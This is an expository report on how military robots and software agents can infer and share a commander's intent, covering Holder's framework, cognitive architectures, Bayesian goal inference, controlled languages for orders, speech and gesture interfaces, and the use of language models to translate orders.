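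US Army orders include the intent of commanders two levels up, so that subordinates can change their plans and still serve the larger purpose. Holder reviews evidence that this often fails between people. In a field experiment by Shattuck, battalion commanders wrote orders that their company commanders used to make plans. Each company commander then received reports of unexpected events. In one report, the company could no longer complete its mission but could still serve the battalion commander's purpose. In another, it had finished its mission early and had to decide what to do next.

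The battalion commanders judged that 17 of the 32 responses matched their intent. Six of those matched poorly, leaving 11 good matches, about a third of the total. Officers who had worked together longer did not do significantly better, and some pairs disagreed about what terms such as "delay" meant. An agent that matched its commander's intent half the time would do about as well as these officers, though a commander may tolerate a misjudgment from a captain more readily than from software.

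How commanders write their intent also matters. Klein collected 97 intent statements, which ranged from 21 to 484 words and often did not follow the Army's own guidance on what to include. In an experiment, Winner and colleagues compared statements that named a preferred course of action with statements that gave priorities, such as how to weigh risk against cost. People interpreted the priorities more consistently and adapted better when the situation changed. This is encouraging for software, because priorities are much easier to encode than an officer's unstated preferences.

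### Seven types of intent behaviour

Holder's framework ranks what a robot might do with an order by how much interpretation and unstated knowledge it needs.

| Type | Example | What the robot needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic command | "Go to Waypoint 1 and watch" | A list of commands, a route and a map |
| 2. Ambiguous reference | "Go behind the parked car" | Which car, and behind it from whose viewpoint |
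| 3. Performance condition | "Go there undetected" | Terrain, lines of sight and where the enemy is |
| 4. Working out the task | "Search buildings in area A to identify threats" | What counts as a threat, where to look and for how long |
| 5. Adapting the task | Breaks off a search to help a wounded soldier | Priorities, the phases of the mission and its desired end |
| 6. Several people | Takes requests from a whole team | Each person's role and whose request comes first |
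| 7. Little human input | Chooses its own tasks to support the mission | The risks and rewards of each possible action |

According to Holder, only types 4 and above test whether a robot understands intent. With the first three, the operator tells the robot what to do, and the robot only works out how to do it. A robot told to search buildings for threats has to turn that goal into actions, such as checking windows and roofs. It also has to decide when it is sure enough to move on. If it moves on once it is 70% sure that an alley is clear, it will cover more ground than if it waits for 90%, but it will miss more threats.

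The ranking is only a rough guide to difficulty, and Holder acknowledges that some later types may be easier than earlier ones in particular applications. Type 6 also differs in kind from the others, because a robot can take even basic commands from several people.

Holder asked members of the project team what intent meant to them, and most described details of a command, such as its urgency or the object it referred to. One wanted typical behaviours "hard coded" and each experiment limited to one intent input and one change in behaviour. Another asked whether a robot that speeds up when told a task is urgent is inferring anything. It probably isn't if a programmer wrote the rule "urgent means faster", but it would be if it worked out that the task was urgent from the fact that soldiers nearby were under fire.

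People can infer what others intend because they share much knowledge that nobody puts into orders. Researchers call this implicit intent, and it includes the habits, values and expectations that soldiers pick up through experience. Teams with less of it need more explicit instructions. Holder did not expect robots to use much implicit knowledge in the near term and suggested giving them rules instead, such as always putting casualties first. But if operators have to write down everything a soldier would take for granted, preparing the robot may take more work than the robot saves.

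### How cognitive architectures work

Soar and ACT-R are two of the best-known cognitive architectures, which are program structures modelled on human thinking. Both rely heavily on production rules, which pair conditions with an action, such as "if the goal is to enter and the door is blocked, look for another door".

Soar keeps a description of the current situation and goal in working memory. Some of its rules propose actions, and others assign preferences among them. If these preferences don't determine which action to take, Soar sets up a subgoal to resolve the deadlock. It can then store the solution as a new rule so that the same deadlock doesn't recur.

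ACT-R divides the work among modules. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, list modules for vision, movement, memory, the model's intentions for completing its task and its picture of the problem. A central system of rules connects them and fires one rule at a time. ACT-R can also forget. Each fact in memory has an activation that rises with use and fades with time:

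activation = ln(sum of t^−0.5 over every past use)

Here t is the number of seconds since each use. A fact that the model used once, 100 seconds ago, has an activation of ln(0.1), or about −2.3. If the model used it four times at about that time, the activation is ln(0.4), or about −0.9, and the model is more likely to retrieve it.

The Army Research Laboratory's architecture is SS-RICS, the Symbolic and Subsymbolic Robotics Intelligence Control System. Kelley and Avery (2010), in *A cognitive robotics system*, describe it as a production system organised around goals and loosely based on ACT-R. They found that a robot needed several parts of cognition, including long-term memory and perception, before it could show any general intelligence. A model of a person reading a screen can start from words and numbers, but a robot has to recognise a door from raw sensor readings before it can use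 a rule about doors.

Designers of belief-desire-intention agents describe an agent by its beliefs, its desires and the plan it has committed to, without trying to reproduce human memory or reaction times. For example, a robot might believe that a bridge is open, want to reach the far bank and intend to cross the bridge. If it learns that the bridge has collapsed, it drops that intention and looks for another plan. The "intention" in the name is the agent's own, so the agent has no information about its operator's goals unless a designer also gives it beliefs about them.

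### Finding the back door

The laboratory's researchers used a task called "find the backdoor" to develop both SS-RICS and the language for commanding it. A small robot received a simple command and had to get around obstacles to the right door. Barnes and colleagues explain that it found its way using memories, which it sorted into boring and novel. A memory was boring if little changed, as when the robot drove along a blank wall. The robot remembered the points where a boring stretch gave way to something new, such as a corner, and used them to build a map to the door.

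This saves the robot from treating every metre of wall as equally important. Without this, recalling past events can take a lot of work. *Robotic Dreams* (Kelley, 2014) compared three ways for SS-RICS to recognise an event it had met before. The simplest stored every memory and searched them all for a match, so a robot with 10,000 memories might have to make 10,000 comparisons for each new event.

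Barnes and colleagues describe the method but report no success rate, so the task suggests that the approach can work but doesn't show how often. The task also tests only whether a robot can reach the door, whereas the robot that the enemy ran past would have needed to know why someone wanted it there.

### A synthetic pilot in a human team

Researchers tested an ACT-R agent more thoroughly as part of a team that flies a simulated reconnaissance drone. The navigator plans the route and passes on speed and altitude limits, the pilot flies the drone, and the photographer takes pictures of ground targets. The three communicate by text during 40-minute missions. The navigator should send the pilot information about each target, the pilot and photographer should agree on an altitude and speed for it, and the photographer should then tell both teammates whether the picture is good.

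The agent took the pilot's place. Cooke and colleagues call it one of the largest cognitive models ever built, with 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It could read messages with spelling mistakes. In 120 test runs with simple software agents as teammates, it scored 889, compared with an average of 767 for human pilots. Those teammates may have been easier to work with than people.

*Maintaining Team Training Efficacy with Autonomous Synthetic Teammates* (Myers, 2016) reports a trial in which half the teams had a synthetic pilot and half were all human. The agent did not hinder the performance of the team or its human members. However, the human members may have changed how they worked to make up for some of its weaknesses. A team score can't separate the agent's contribution from the effect of people working around it.

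Before the trial, Cooke and colleagues expected the agent to do better alone than as a team player. They predicted it would send and request information at the wrong times, interrupt at bad moments, give its teammates little backup and fail to adapt to differences between them. A good human teammate avoids such mistakes partly by working out what the others are trying to do.

People may also tell an agent less than they would tell a human teammate. *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013) describes an experiment in which all three team members were human, but some teams believed that the third was software. In preliminary observations, teammates sent the supposed agent terse messages and ignored it. If people told a real agent so little, it would be harder for the agent to infer their intent from what they say.

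### Does an agent need to think like a person?

Myers's synthetic pilot imitates people in detail. To select a destination, it clicks forwards or backwards through an alphabetical list of 109 waypoints. It decides which way to go by recalling chunks of the alphabet, grouped as they are in the alphabet song. It also can't read a message and fly at the same time, because both tasks need the same central rule system.

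These limits make sense for an agent meant for training, because someone who practises with a perfect partner may be unprepared for a human one who is slow or forgets things. But a commander gains nothing from a combat agent that forgets an altitude limit, and a few lines of ordinary code could find the waypoint faster and without mistakes.

The five main components Myers describes analyse language, represent the situation, operate the controls, manage dialogue and write messages. None is specifically for working out what a teammate wants. An agent can therefore reason in a human-like way without having a model of its operator's goals, and it can also have such a model without human-like reasoning. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, the PsychSim system gave simulated people in a school, including a teacher and a bully, beliefs about one another that affected their behaviour. The robot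 that explained its advice by comparing expected costs also used PsychSim to model its human partner.

Barnes and colleagues consider human-like architectures promising because the human brain copes well with complex environments. They also expect people and agents to exchange information more easily if both store knowledge in similar ways. But they see no reason to rely on human-like architectures alone. Army robots, for example, have located objects in dangerous buildings using simultaneous localisation and mapping, a mathematical method that builds a map while tracking the robot's position on it.

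A purpose-built algorithm may well be a better choice than a human-like architecture if the operator can understand its output. IMPACT's planner doesn't reason as people do, but operators can compare its plans on a graph. A human-like architecture may still be hard to follow, because few operators could predict what 2,400 rules will do together, even if each rule resembles a human thought.

Researchers also disagree about whether an agent needs a theory of mind. Holder left it out of the framework because soldiers give robots tasks, answer their questions truthfully and don't need them to reason about mental states in general. Rules could cover the useful parts, such as seeing a street from a soldier's position. Barnes and colleagues argue that agents without a theory of mind struggle to anticipate what people will need. Holder's view seems reasonable for an agent that can stop and ask, but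 is less convincing for one that has to keep radio silence.

### Inferring a goal from an action

One purpose-built method uses Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of each possible goal when the operator does something:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The probability of a goal given an action is proportional to how likely the action would be under that goal, times the prior, which is how likely the goal was before the action.

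Suppose an operator wants either to screen the flank (watch the unit's side for an approaching enemy) or to search a village. The agent uses the mission plan to assign these goals prior probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The operator then sends a drone to circle the village. The agent estimates that an operator would do this 20% of the time when screening the flank and 80% of the time when searching the village.

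| Goal | Prior | Probability of the action under this goal | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen the flank | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 0.37 |
| Search the village | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63 |

The village is now the more likely goal, but the agent shouldn't necessarily send ground robots there. Suppose the penalty is 10 points for acting on the wrong goal and 2 points for asking the operator. If the agent acts as though the goal is the village, its expected penalty is 0.37 × 10, or about 3.7 points. That is more than the penalty for asking, so it should ask. With these penalties, it should act without asking only when it is more than 80% sure.

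More evidence can make it unnecessary for the agent to ask. Suppose the operator next zooms in on the doors of houses, and that this is 10% likely if the operator is screening the flank and 60% likely if the operator is searching the village. The probability that the operator is searching the village rises to about 0.91. Acting without asking now has an expected loss of about 0.9, which is less than the loss from asking.

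Errors are rarely equally bad, however. Suppose that searching the village by mistake leaves the flank open, a loss of 30, while screening the flank by mistake only delays the search, a loss of 5. At the earlier point where the village had a probability of 0.63, searching would have an expected loss of about 11, and screening about 3.2. The agent should still ask if a question carries a loss of 2. But if the loss is 4, perhaps because a radio message could give away the unit's position, the agent should screen the flank, even though this is the less likely goal.

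The agent's inference depends heavily on the probabilities it starts with. If operators who are screening the flank actually circle the village 40% of the time, the probability that the village is the goal is only 0.46, and screening the flank becomes the more likely goal. Designers can estimate such probabilities from records of exercises or by assuming that people choose efficient ways to reach their goals. But people under fire may not act as they did in exercises, and they may not act efficiently.

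A more serious problem arises when the operator's goal isn't on the agent's list. If the operator is circling the village to plan an evacuation, the agent will still divide all the probability between the flank and the village search. Designers can add "something else" as a third option. Suppose it has a prior of 0.1, the other two priors shrink in proportion, and the action is 50% likely under it. The probability of the village search then drops to about 0.55, and "something else" gets 0.13. This gives the agent more reason to ask the operator, though it still won't identify evacuation as the goal by itself.

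An operator who supervises many agents also gets more questions. Before asking one, an agent could check whether the possible goals call for different actions. If a drone can see both the flank and the village from the ridge, the agent can send it there without knowing which one the operator has in mind.

### Assistants that watch the pilot

An agent can also learn about its operator by watching them work. Axel Schulte and colleagues at the Bundeswehr University Munich have built cockpit assistants that infer what a pilot is doing from evidence such as where they are looking and which controls they touch. The assistants also estimate the pilot's workload. If the pilot neglects an urgent task, the assistant first draws their attention to it. If that isn't enough, it simplifies the task, and it takes over only as a last resort.

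These assistants therefore need to identify both the task the pilot is doing and the task the pilot should be doing. If the pilot is studying the fuel display while a threat approaches, the assistant can detect the mismatch. But the pilot may be checking the fuel because they plan to escape by a longer route. The assistant can't tell this from the activity alone, so a warning might help, or it might distract a pilot who has already dealt with the problem.

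### Planning from stated intent

Operators can reduce how much an agent has to infer by stating their priorities. In IMPACT, for example, they tell the agents how much timeliness matters.

Military intent usually has several parts, such as reaching an objective quickly with as few deaths as possible. A planner that combines these parts into one score needs a weight for each. Suppose plan A takes 20 minutes and has an expected loss of one soldier, while plan B takes 50 minutes with no expected losses. If each minute adds 1 penalty point and each expected death adds 25, plan A gets 45 points and plan B gets 50, so the planner chooses A. If each expected death adds 40 points, plan A gets 60 and the planner chooses B. Few commanders would say how many minutes a soldier's life is worth, and many would object to setting such a figure at all. Designers can set a firm limit on expected losses instead,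 but the planner then rejects a plan that exceeds the limit even slightly, however much time it saves.

Language models can start from the commander's own words. COA-GPT, a system that Army Research Laboratory researchers presented in 2024, gave a language model military doctrine and a mission described in text and images. The model drafted courses of action within seconds and could revise them in response to the commander's comments. The researchers compared the system with agents that had learned by trial and error in a military version of the computer game StarCraft II.

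After a US Air Force experiment in 2025, Major General Robert Claude said that software had produced more courses of action than human planners, and much faster, but that they weren't necessarily all viable. Even a viable plan can miss the commander's purpose. For example, it might seize a bridge quickly by destroying the road that leads to it, when the commander wanted the bridge for a supply convoy.

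A language model may well know that armies usually capture bridges to use them, which is some of the implicit knowledge that Holder thought robots would lack. But it may fill a gap in the order with a plausible assumption without telling the operator. The operator could ask it to list its assumptions and draft a plan for each reasonable reading of the order. The ambiguity matters only if the plans differ, in which case the commander can see which words need explaining.

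Testers can change one part of the operator's stated intent and see whether the plan changes as it should. If "before dawn" becomes "without civilian casualties", a planner that still proposes the same bombardment is probably ignoring the intent. Testers can also change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a unit's name, and check that the plan stays the same.

### Conflicting orders and changing intent

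Suppose a captain orders a robot to stay at a bridge, and a sergeant there later tells it to leave because the bridge is about to collapse. A robot that always obeys the higher rank would stay despite the danger, but if it always obeyed the latest order, any private could overrule the captain. Holder's sixth type requires the robot to recognise whose input is valid and which requests take priority, but the framework doesn't include rules for either.

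A soldier would probably leave, assuming that the captain didn't know about the bridge and would want the same. A robot could reason similarly, but it would then be disobeying a captain based on its own guess. It might be safer to give the sergeant authority in advance over immediate dangers, and have the robot tell the captain what it has done. That wouldn't settle every case, because people can disagree about what counts as an immediate danger.

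Intent also changes during a mission. Holder reports Neely's proposal for a statement of intent that covers the whole operation, with short-term updates on a shared digital picture of the battlefield. An agent could read these updates directly while its link works. Without the link, it has to infer the change from what people do. For example, when soldiers enter a building, a robot has to recognize that they now need it to watch the exits instead of scouting ahead.

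Bayesian inference can be slow to detect a change in the operator's goal. Suppose the agent assigns a 91% probability to the goal of searching the village. The operator then switches to screening the flank and does something that is 60% likely under that goal and 10% likely under the village search. The agent still assigns a 63% probability to the village search, because the earlier evidence counts against the new goal.

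Designers can have the agent assume some chance that the goal has changed between actions. If that chance is 20%, the same action lowers the probability of the village to 0.33, and the agent is uncertain enough to ask. But the agent will also become less sure when the goal hasn't changed, and will ask more unnecessary questions. The right figure depends on how often the operator's intent changes, and it probably changes much more often in an ambush than on a routine patrol.

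### How to test an agent's grasp of intent

Holder intended the seven types as a benchmark "of sorts", but they come with no test missions or pass marks. According to a briefing in the same report, a test should include events that nobody anticipated, because a robot that only follows its plan doesn't show whether it understands intent. The test should also include moments when the robot has to choose for itself, ask for guidance or decide with a person, such as when two suspects run in different directions.

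Researchers could adapt Shattuck's experiment to test how well agents infer intent. Commanders would write their orders and say what they would want done if certain things went wrong. Human subordinates and agents would then respond to the same reports of unexpected events, and the commanders would judge the responses without knowing which came from agents. The results would show whether an agent did better or worse than the people it was meant to help.

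The score would have to cover the agent's questions as well as its actions. Otherwise, an agent could get full marks by asking about everything, while one that never asked might do well on easy missions and badly on the few that mattered. Testers should also keep the events secret from developers. If developers know that a fleeing enemy will run along the side of the house, they can write a rule for it, and the robot will pass without inferring why its operator wanted it at the back door.

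## How operators and agents share a vocabulary

An agent has less to infer when it and its operator mean the same things by the same words. Knowing the same words doesn't guarantee this. The officers in Shattuck's experiment had the same military vocabulary, but some still disagreed about what "delay" meant.

Barnes and colleagues explain that a common language needs matching syntax, semantics and pragmatics. Syntax is the set of rules for combining words. "The drone follows the truck" and "the truck follows the drone" use the same words but are different commands. Semantics is what the words mean. In "go to the bank", the bank could be a riverbank or a place that keeps money. Pragmatics is the use of context to work out what the speaker wants. If someone tells a robot to "put a glass of water down", dropping the glass would fit both the words and the grammar. A person would look for a table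 and ask only if there was no obvious place to put the glass. Barnes and colleagues want an agent to interpret the command the same way.

A word missing from an agent's vocabulary causes less trouble than a word with two meanings. An agent with no entry for "bank" can report that it's missing, but one with the wrong entry may drive to the wrong place.

### Three grades of language

Barnes and colleagues distinguish fixed commands, controlled language and open conversation. A controlled language is a restricted form of a natural language that people can read and machines can process without ambiguity.

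| | Fixed commands | Controlled language | Open conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "Move to the north side of building Alpha" | "The truck T7 weighs 30 tonnes" | "See if that truck can get over the bridge" |
| Vocabulary | Small | Larger, with defined terms for one subject | Unlimited |
| Training for the operator | A short lesson | More for writing than for reading | Little or none |
| Typical error | The software confuses two commands or has none that fits | The software rejects ordinary wording or lacks a term for something new | The software settles on a plausible but wrong meaning |

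In practice the first two overlap, because a set of fixed commands can grow until it needs grammar and definitions. Fixed commands may always be enough for a robot that only has to move, stop and watch, but they will soon be too limited for an operator who wants to discuss why a plan failed.

### A vocabulary from soldiers' own commands

Designers can make fixed commands easier to learn by using phrases that soldiers would choose anyway. In *Development of a Squad Level Vocabulary for Human-Robot Interaction*, Barber, Wohleber and colleagues (2014) asked 31 soldiers at Fort Benning, Georgia, how they would command an autonomous robot. The soldiers saw pictures of a landscape with two buildings, a robot and a figure representing themselves. An X marked the place where the robot should go or look, so that the question would not suggest phrases such as "near the building" or "on the right side".

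The soldiers told the robot to move somewhere, watch a place or report obstacles. In the second part of the survey they also had a map with compass directions and building names. Later parts included multiple-choice questions with wording from Army manuals. The soldiers handed in each part before starting the next, so they couldn't use new information to revise earlier answers.

The researchers split each written command into parts, such as the movement and the position. For each part, they chose the most common type of phrase, then the most common words. With the map, the recommended wording changed from "left", "right", "front" and "back" to compass directions and building names. For some commands, no wording was clearly the most common. Different questions about skipping a building, for example, led to "avoid location", "skip landmark" and "move past building". A robot might reasonably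 treat these as different orders, keeping well away from the building in one case and driving along its wall in another.

The soldiers wrote their answers on paper, so the vocabulary may differ from what they would say in combat. The researchers also left out commands that steered the robot step by step, such as a distance north followed by a distance east, because an autonomous robot shouldn't need them. But a soldier whose robot keeps going the wrong way may well start giving those commands. Barber and colleagues call the phrases a first step rather than exact recommendations.

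### What the speech tests found

Harris and Barber (2014), in *Speech And Gesture Interfaces For Squad-Level Human-Robot Teaming*, tested commercial speech recognition software on a vocabulary based on the Fort Benning survey. According to Barnes and colleagues, the software was generally 70–80% accurate when it chose only among the robot's commands, but only about 5% accurate with a much larger vocabulary. The larger vocabulary probably contained more words that sounded alike. For example, software that chooses among only four compass directions is unlikely to mistake "north" for "fourth" or "forth".

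Barber, Howard and Walter cite a much higher accuracy of 98.96% for one Microsoft product with a squad-level vocabulary in *A Multimodal Interface for Real-Time Soldier-Robot Teaming*. The lower range may cover several products and microphones, since Barnes and colleagues say the type of audio sensor affected accuracy. If errors are independent, software that is 75% accurate gets five commands in a row right about 24% of the time, compared with about 95% for software that is 98.96% accurate.

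The Microsoft product needed a list of every combination of words it might hear. To keep the robot from acting on ordinary conversation, soldiers had to begin each order with its call sign, "husky", and the interface ignored low-confidence results. These precautions reduced false commands, but a soldier who forgot the call sign in an emergency would get no response.

The 5% figure is out of date, because modern speech recognition uses neural networks trained on large collections of speech and can transcribe open conversation without a short list of permitted phrases. Army researchers have also become more ambitious. In Federal News Network's *Army seeks a way for soldiers to team up with robots*, Felix Gervits, a computer scientist at the Army's research command, said the aim was "unrestricted communication", with soldiers' heads up and hands free.

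Success in a quiet office is weak evidence that speech recognition will work in combat, though. Barber and colleagues list gunfire and echoes as problems, along with stress, fear, sickness and pain, which can change a speaker's voice. Public results for 2025 and 2026 software under these conditions are scarce. A useful field test would report the noise level, the microphone, and a separate count of errors that reverse an order, such as a missed "don't", because these could be fatal while other errors, such as a missed "please", are harmless.

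### From a Controlled English sentence to a reason

US Army and British scientists developed Controlled English, a restricted form of English that people can read and write and that software translates into logic. A simplified example follows.

1. An operator writes, "The truck T7 weighs 30 tonnes."
2. The software stores two facts: truck(T7) and weight(T7, 30).
3. It already has the facts bridge(B2) and limit(B2, 20), and a rule that a truck can't cross a bridge if it weighs more than the bridge's load limit:

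   truck(x) and bridge(y) and weight(x, w) and limit(y, m) and w > m → cannot_cross(x, y)

4. Since 30 is more than 20, the software infers cannot_cross(T7, B2).
5. It turns the result and the facts behind it back into a sentence: "T7 cannot cross B2 because T7 weighs 30 tonnes and B2 has a load limit of 20 tonnes."

The reason in the last step comes directly from the software's inference, whereas a language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. An operator who knows that engineers have strengthened the bridge can change its weight limit to 40 tonnes, and the software will remove the objection.

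But a clearly worded rule can still be wrong. Two 15-tonne trucks would each satisfy this rule, so the software wouldn't flag a problem if both crossed at once and put 30 tonnes on the bridge. The clear wording does let an engineer read the rule and find the mistake.

Barnes and colleagues describe a more complicated use of Controlled English, in which software learned from working with a military intelligence officer and then helped a human partner analyse intelligence in a laboratory. They warn that such software may be brittle when something new appears. If the convoy finds a ferry instead of a bridge and nobody has defined "ferry", the software can't reason about the crossing until someone adds the term.

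### Languages for military orders

Armies have also developed languages for orders. A Battle Management Language breaks an order into fields for who does what, where, when and why. Coalition Battle Management Language is a version for multinational forces. C2SIM, short for "command and control systems to simulation systems", builds on it and adds a way to describe the starting situation.

The slide deck *C2 to Simulation Interoperability (C2SIM)* traces this work to a 2003 US Army experiment that aimed to remove ambiguity from task descriptions. NATO and a standards organisation then developed it further. The same order can go to a headquarters computer, a simulation or a robotic force, so staff don't have to retype it for each. NATO groups also adapted the format to warning orders, changes to orders, situation reports and acknowledgements.

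Soldiers can use battle management language in speech too. Tunstel, Gordge and colleagues (2017), in *Vocal human-robot interaction inspired by Battle management language*, built a prototype that let people give a robot spoken commands in a similar style. They chose this style because military users already knew it and because unrestricted speech is harder to process.

Dividing an order into fields makes omissions easy to spot. If the "when" field is empty, software can block the order. But it can't check whether the sender and the recipient mean the same thing by the word in the "what" field.

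### One order from start to finish

Suppose that at 20:45 an operator types "secure the bridge" to an agent that directs two ground robots and a drone.

1. **Candidate meanings.** The agent finds four: capture the bridge from the enemy, guard it against attack, search it for explosives or close it to traffic. Its map shows no enemy on the bridge, so it drops the first.
2. **Clarifying question.** The agent asks, "Should the robots guard the bridge, search it for explosives or close it to traffic?" The operator answers that they should guard it and keep the road open for a supply convoy at 02:00.
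3. **Structured order.** The agent fills in the fields. Who: ground robots 1 and 2 and the drone. What: guard the bridge and leave the road open. Where: North Bridge and 200 metres of road at each end. When: 21:00 to 02:00. Why: so that the convoy can cross.
4. **Readback.** The agent describes the result in ordinary words: "The robots will watch both ends of North Bridge from 21:00 and leave at 02:00. Traffic can keep crossing."
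5. **Correction and confirmation.** The operator notices that the robots would leave just as the convoy arrived, and tells the agent to keep them there until the last truck has crossed. The agent reads back the new end time, the operator confirms it, and only then does the agent send the orders.

The operator gave no end time, so the agent filled one in, and the readback revealed the mistake. An agent should probably highlight such additions, because an operator who confirms dozens of readbacks a day may stop reading them carefully.

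Now suppose the agent has only one definition of "secure", which is to stop all movement across a place. It detects no ambiguity, so it doesn't ask for clarification. It reads back, "Secure North Bridge from 21:00," and the operator, who wants the road open, confirms. The robots park across the road. At 21:05 the agent reports that the bridge is secure, which is true by its definition, and the operator turns to something else. At 02:00 the convoy has to stop on an exposed road while the operator works out what went wrong.

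Repeating the words hid the disagreement, but a readback that stated the consequence, "No vehicles will be able to cross," would have exposed it. Soldiers use a similar check called a backbrief. Holder explains that the person receiving the information restates the main points in their own words.

Some orders, such as "stop", don't need these steps. A full readback makes more sense when an order has several plausible meanings or the robots can't easily undo the action.

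### Gestures, touch and pictures

Soldiers can't always talk, because their voices may give away their position or the noise may be too loud for a microphone. The prototype that Barber, Howard and Walter built therefore included a glove that recognised nine gestures, such as those for moving forward, pausing and pointing. The wearer made a fist to start a gesture and opened it to finish, which helped the software separate commands from other movements. The glove could detect pointing, but none of the robot's commands used it yet.

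The glove took far less than a millisecond to classify a gesture. Converting a sentence into instructions for the robot took a median of about 0.56 seconds and a maximum of 1.7 seconds. These tests measured only speed, but Kattoju, Barber and colleagues (2016) found in *Technological Evaluation Of Gesture And Speech Interfaces For Enabling Dismounted Soldier-Robot Dialogue* that gesture recognition was highly accurate and that people needed little training.

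An instrumented glove also works in the dark, when another soldier couldn't see a hand signal. But this glove sent its data over Bluetooth, so its signal could be detected even though it made no sound. A unit under strict radio silence might need a wired glove or a camera instead, and a camera needs a clear view of the hand.

Barnes and colleagues also report successful communication with small robots using tactons, which are patterns of touch or vibration with agreed meanings. An agent could, for example, send two pulses to the left side of a soldier's belt to warn of movement on the left. The soldier can keep watching the street but may miss a pulse while running or crawling. Touch suits short warnings much better than explanations, because few people could learn hundreds of vibration patterns.

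Pictures are better for showing which object someone means. In a simulation by Oron-Gilad and colleagues, nine people with combat experience in the Israel Defense Forces played ground commanders who worked with a drone. Commanders and the drone's operator could mark up the drone's images, for instance to show which target to visit next. One display showed snapshots that refreshed as the mission progressed, and the other kept important landmarks fixed as anchor points. The participants found the combination useful for sharing tactical information.

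A person played the part of the agent, so the simulation doesn't show that software could understand the marks. Nine participants are also too few to reveal much about how often such a display leads to mistakes. A circle around a car shows which car the commander means, but not whether the drone should follow it, avoid it or wait for it to leave. The picture may also be 30 seconds old, and another car could have taken the first one's place since then.

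### Language models as translators

Language models let operators write orders in their own words while software fills in the fields the machine needs. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) argues that making people express goals in a machine's format turns a commander into a "low-level programmer". That is a burden during a rescue, and would be at least as great in combat.

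Before the current models, Army researchers built a pipeline that converts sentences with the same meaning into the same representation, even when they are worded differently. A further step adds what the speaker is trying to do, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Army Research to Transform Soldier-Robot Communication*. For example, "Can you go to the door?" is worded as a question about ability but is usually a request. Claire Bonial, one of the researchers, said the pipeline performed as well as people in its first area of use, Defense Advancement's *U.S. Army Research Transforms Soldier-Robot Communications* reports. That means its representations agreed with a human reference about as often as those of different human annotators did.

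*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes using a language model to extract the tasks, constraints, purpose and desired end state from whole written operation orders. The proposal is a design with a battalion-level example, which the paper describes as much simpler than a real operation.

The recent tests come from other fields, so their error rates are only a rough guide to military orders.

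| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026) | Extract 224 facts from satellite test documents | Scores of 0.991–1.000 for one model and 0.980–0.998 for another |
| *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025) | Classify 90 instructions to a robot team | Every misclassified instruction was highly ambiguous |
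| Majeed and Majid (2026) | Turn commands into programs for robot swarms | The best of 11 models scored above 0.60 for similarity to reference programs |

*Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026) compares language models with older, rule-based software at extracting facts from text. Its scores combine the share of extracted facts that were right with the share of real facts that were found, and 1 is perfect. The rule-based software did as well as the models on the text it was designed for, but its score fell to 0.126 when the researchers changed the layout. It failed by returning nothing, which anyone would notice, while the models' errors were plausible values. In three inputs, one model gave the order of tests on three axes as X, Y, Z instead of X, Z, Y. A similar error in a military order could send a convoy through its checkpoints in the wrong order,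 and an operator could miss it because every checkpoint on the screen would be real.

Suppose an operator gives 200 orders a day. A rule-based translator rejects 20 of them, and rewording each takes 15 seconds, so the operator loses five minutes. A language model accepts all 200 but mistranslates four in believable ways. The model is easier to use and fails on fewer orders, yet it could do more harm unless readbacks catch those four.

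The robot-team result in *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025) is encouraging because an agent can ask about an ambiguous instruction. However, the instructions were only for adding a task, reporting an obstacle or changing a priority. An agent that correctly classifies "secure the bridge" as a new task still has to work out what securing the bridge involves.

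*CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) measured similarity with BLEU, a score based on how many short sequences of words two texts share. BLEU doesn't measure how serious an error is, so a 20-word order that says "south" instead of "north" would still score as very similar to the correct one. CommandSwarm also checks each program against a list of actions the swarm can perform, and the farm robots in *One For All* (2025) accept only plans that fit a predefined format. These checks stop a model from inventing an action, but a permitted action at the wrong bridge would still pass.

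*Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) tested language models that translated informal goals for video-game tests into a formal planning language. The models were usually correct, but they made both syntax errors and subtle errors. Syntax errors are often less dangerous than subtle ones because they normally stop the planning software.

Letting the model leave fields blank can reduce silent errors. *OrbitTAMP* (2026), a system for spacecraft that approach one another, turns an operator's command into a partial plan and avoids filling in the rest too early. With this approach, the end time in "secure the bridge" would have stayed empty until the operator or a planner supplied it.

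To test OrbitTAMP, the researchers wrote each correct specification first and generated the command from it, so every command had a known right answer. Some commands used a terse radio style that was new to the system. Starting from a specification makes the test easier than real life, because an operator who says "secure the bridge" may not have decided whether traffic should continue.

*Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) points out that a language model can produce different outputs from the same input, which can make a swarm of drones behave differently. If an agent reads back one translation of the operator's instruction and then generates another to send, the operator may have confirmed a different order from the one the drones carry out. The agent should therefore save the structured order the operator approved and send exactly that to the drones.

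### Coalitions and changing terms

In a coalition, people are more likely to use the same word differently. Holder cites 2002 research that found US and Australian soldiers prioritized different parts of a commander's intent. A Nordic unit might also assume that low levels of violence are preferred, while partners from other countries would need to be told.

A common order language saves translation work. If each of ten countries had its own format, they would need 45 two-way translators to connect every pair, but only ten to connect each country to a common format. But a common format doesn't define "secure". If one country takes "secure the bridge" to mean guard it and another takes it to mean close it, they can exchange valid orders and still misunderstand each other. The partners also need to agree on definitions, which they could test by asking each country's agent what it would do with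 the same order.

Definitions also change during an operation. Soldiers rename buildings, invent abbreviations and start using an old word for a new tactic. If the operator's screen receives an updated vocabulary while an agent is out of radio contact, the operator and the agent may use the same word differently without warning. Including the vocabulary's version number in each order would let the agent detect the mismatch. It could then request the new definition or fall back on a small set of commands that never change, such as "stop" and "return".

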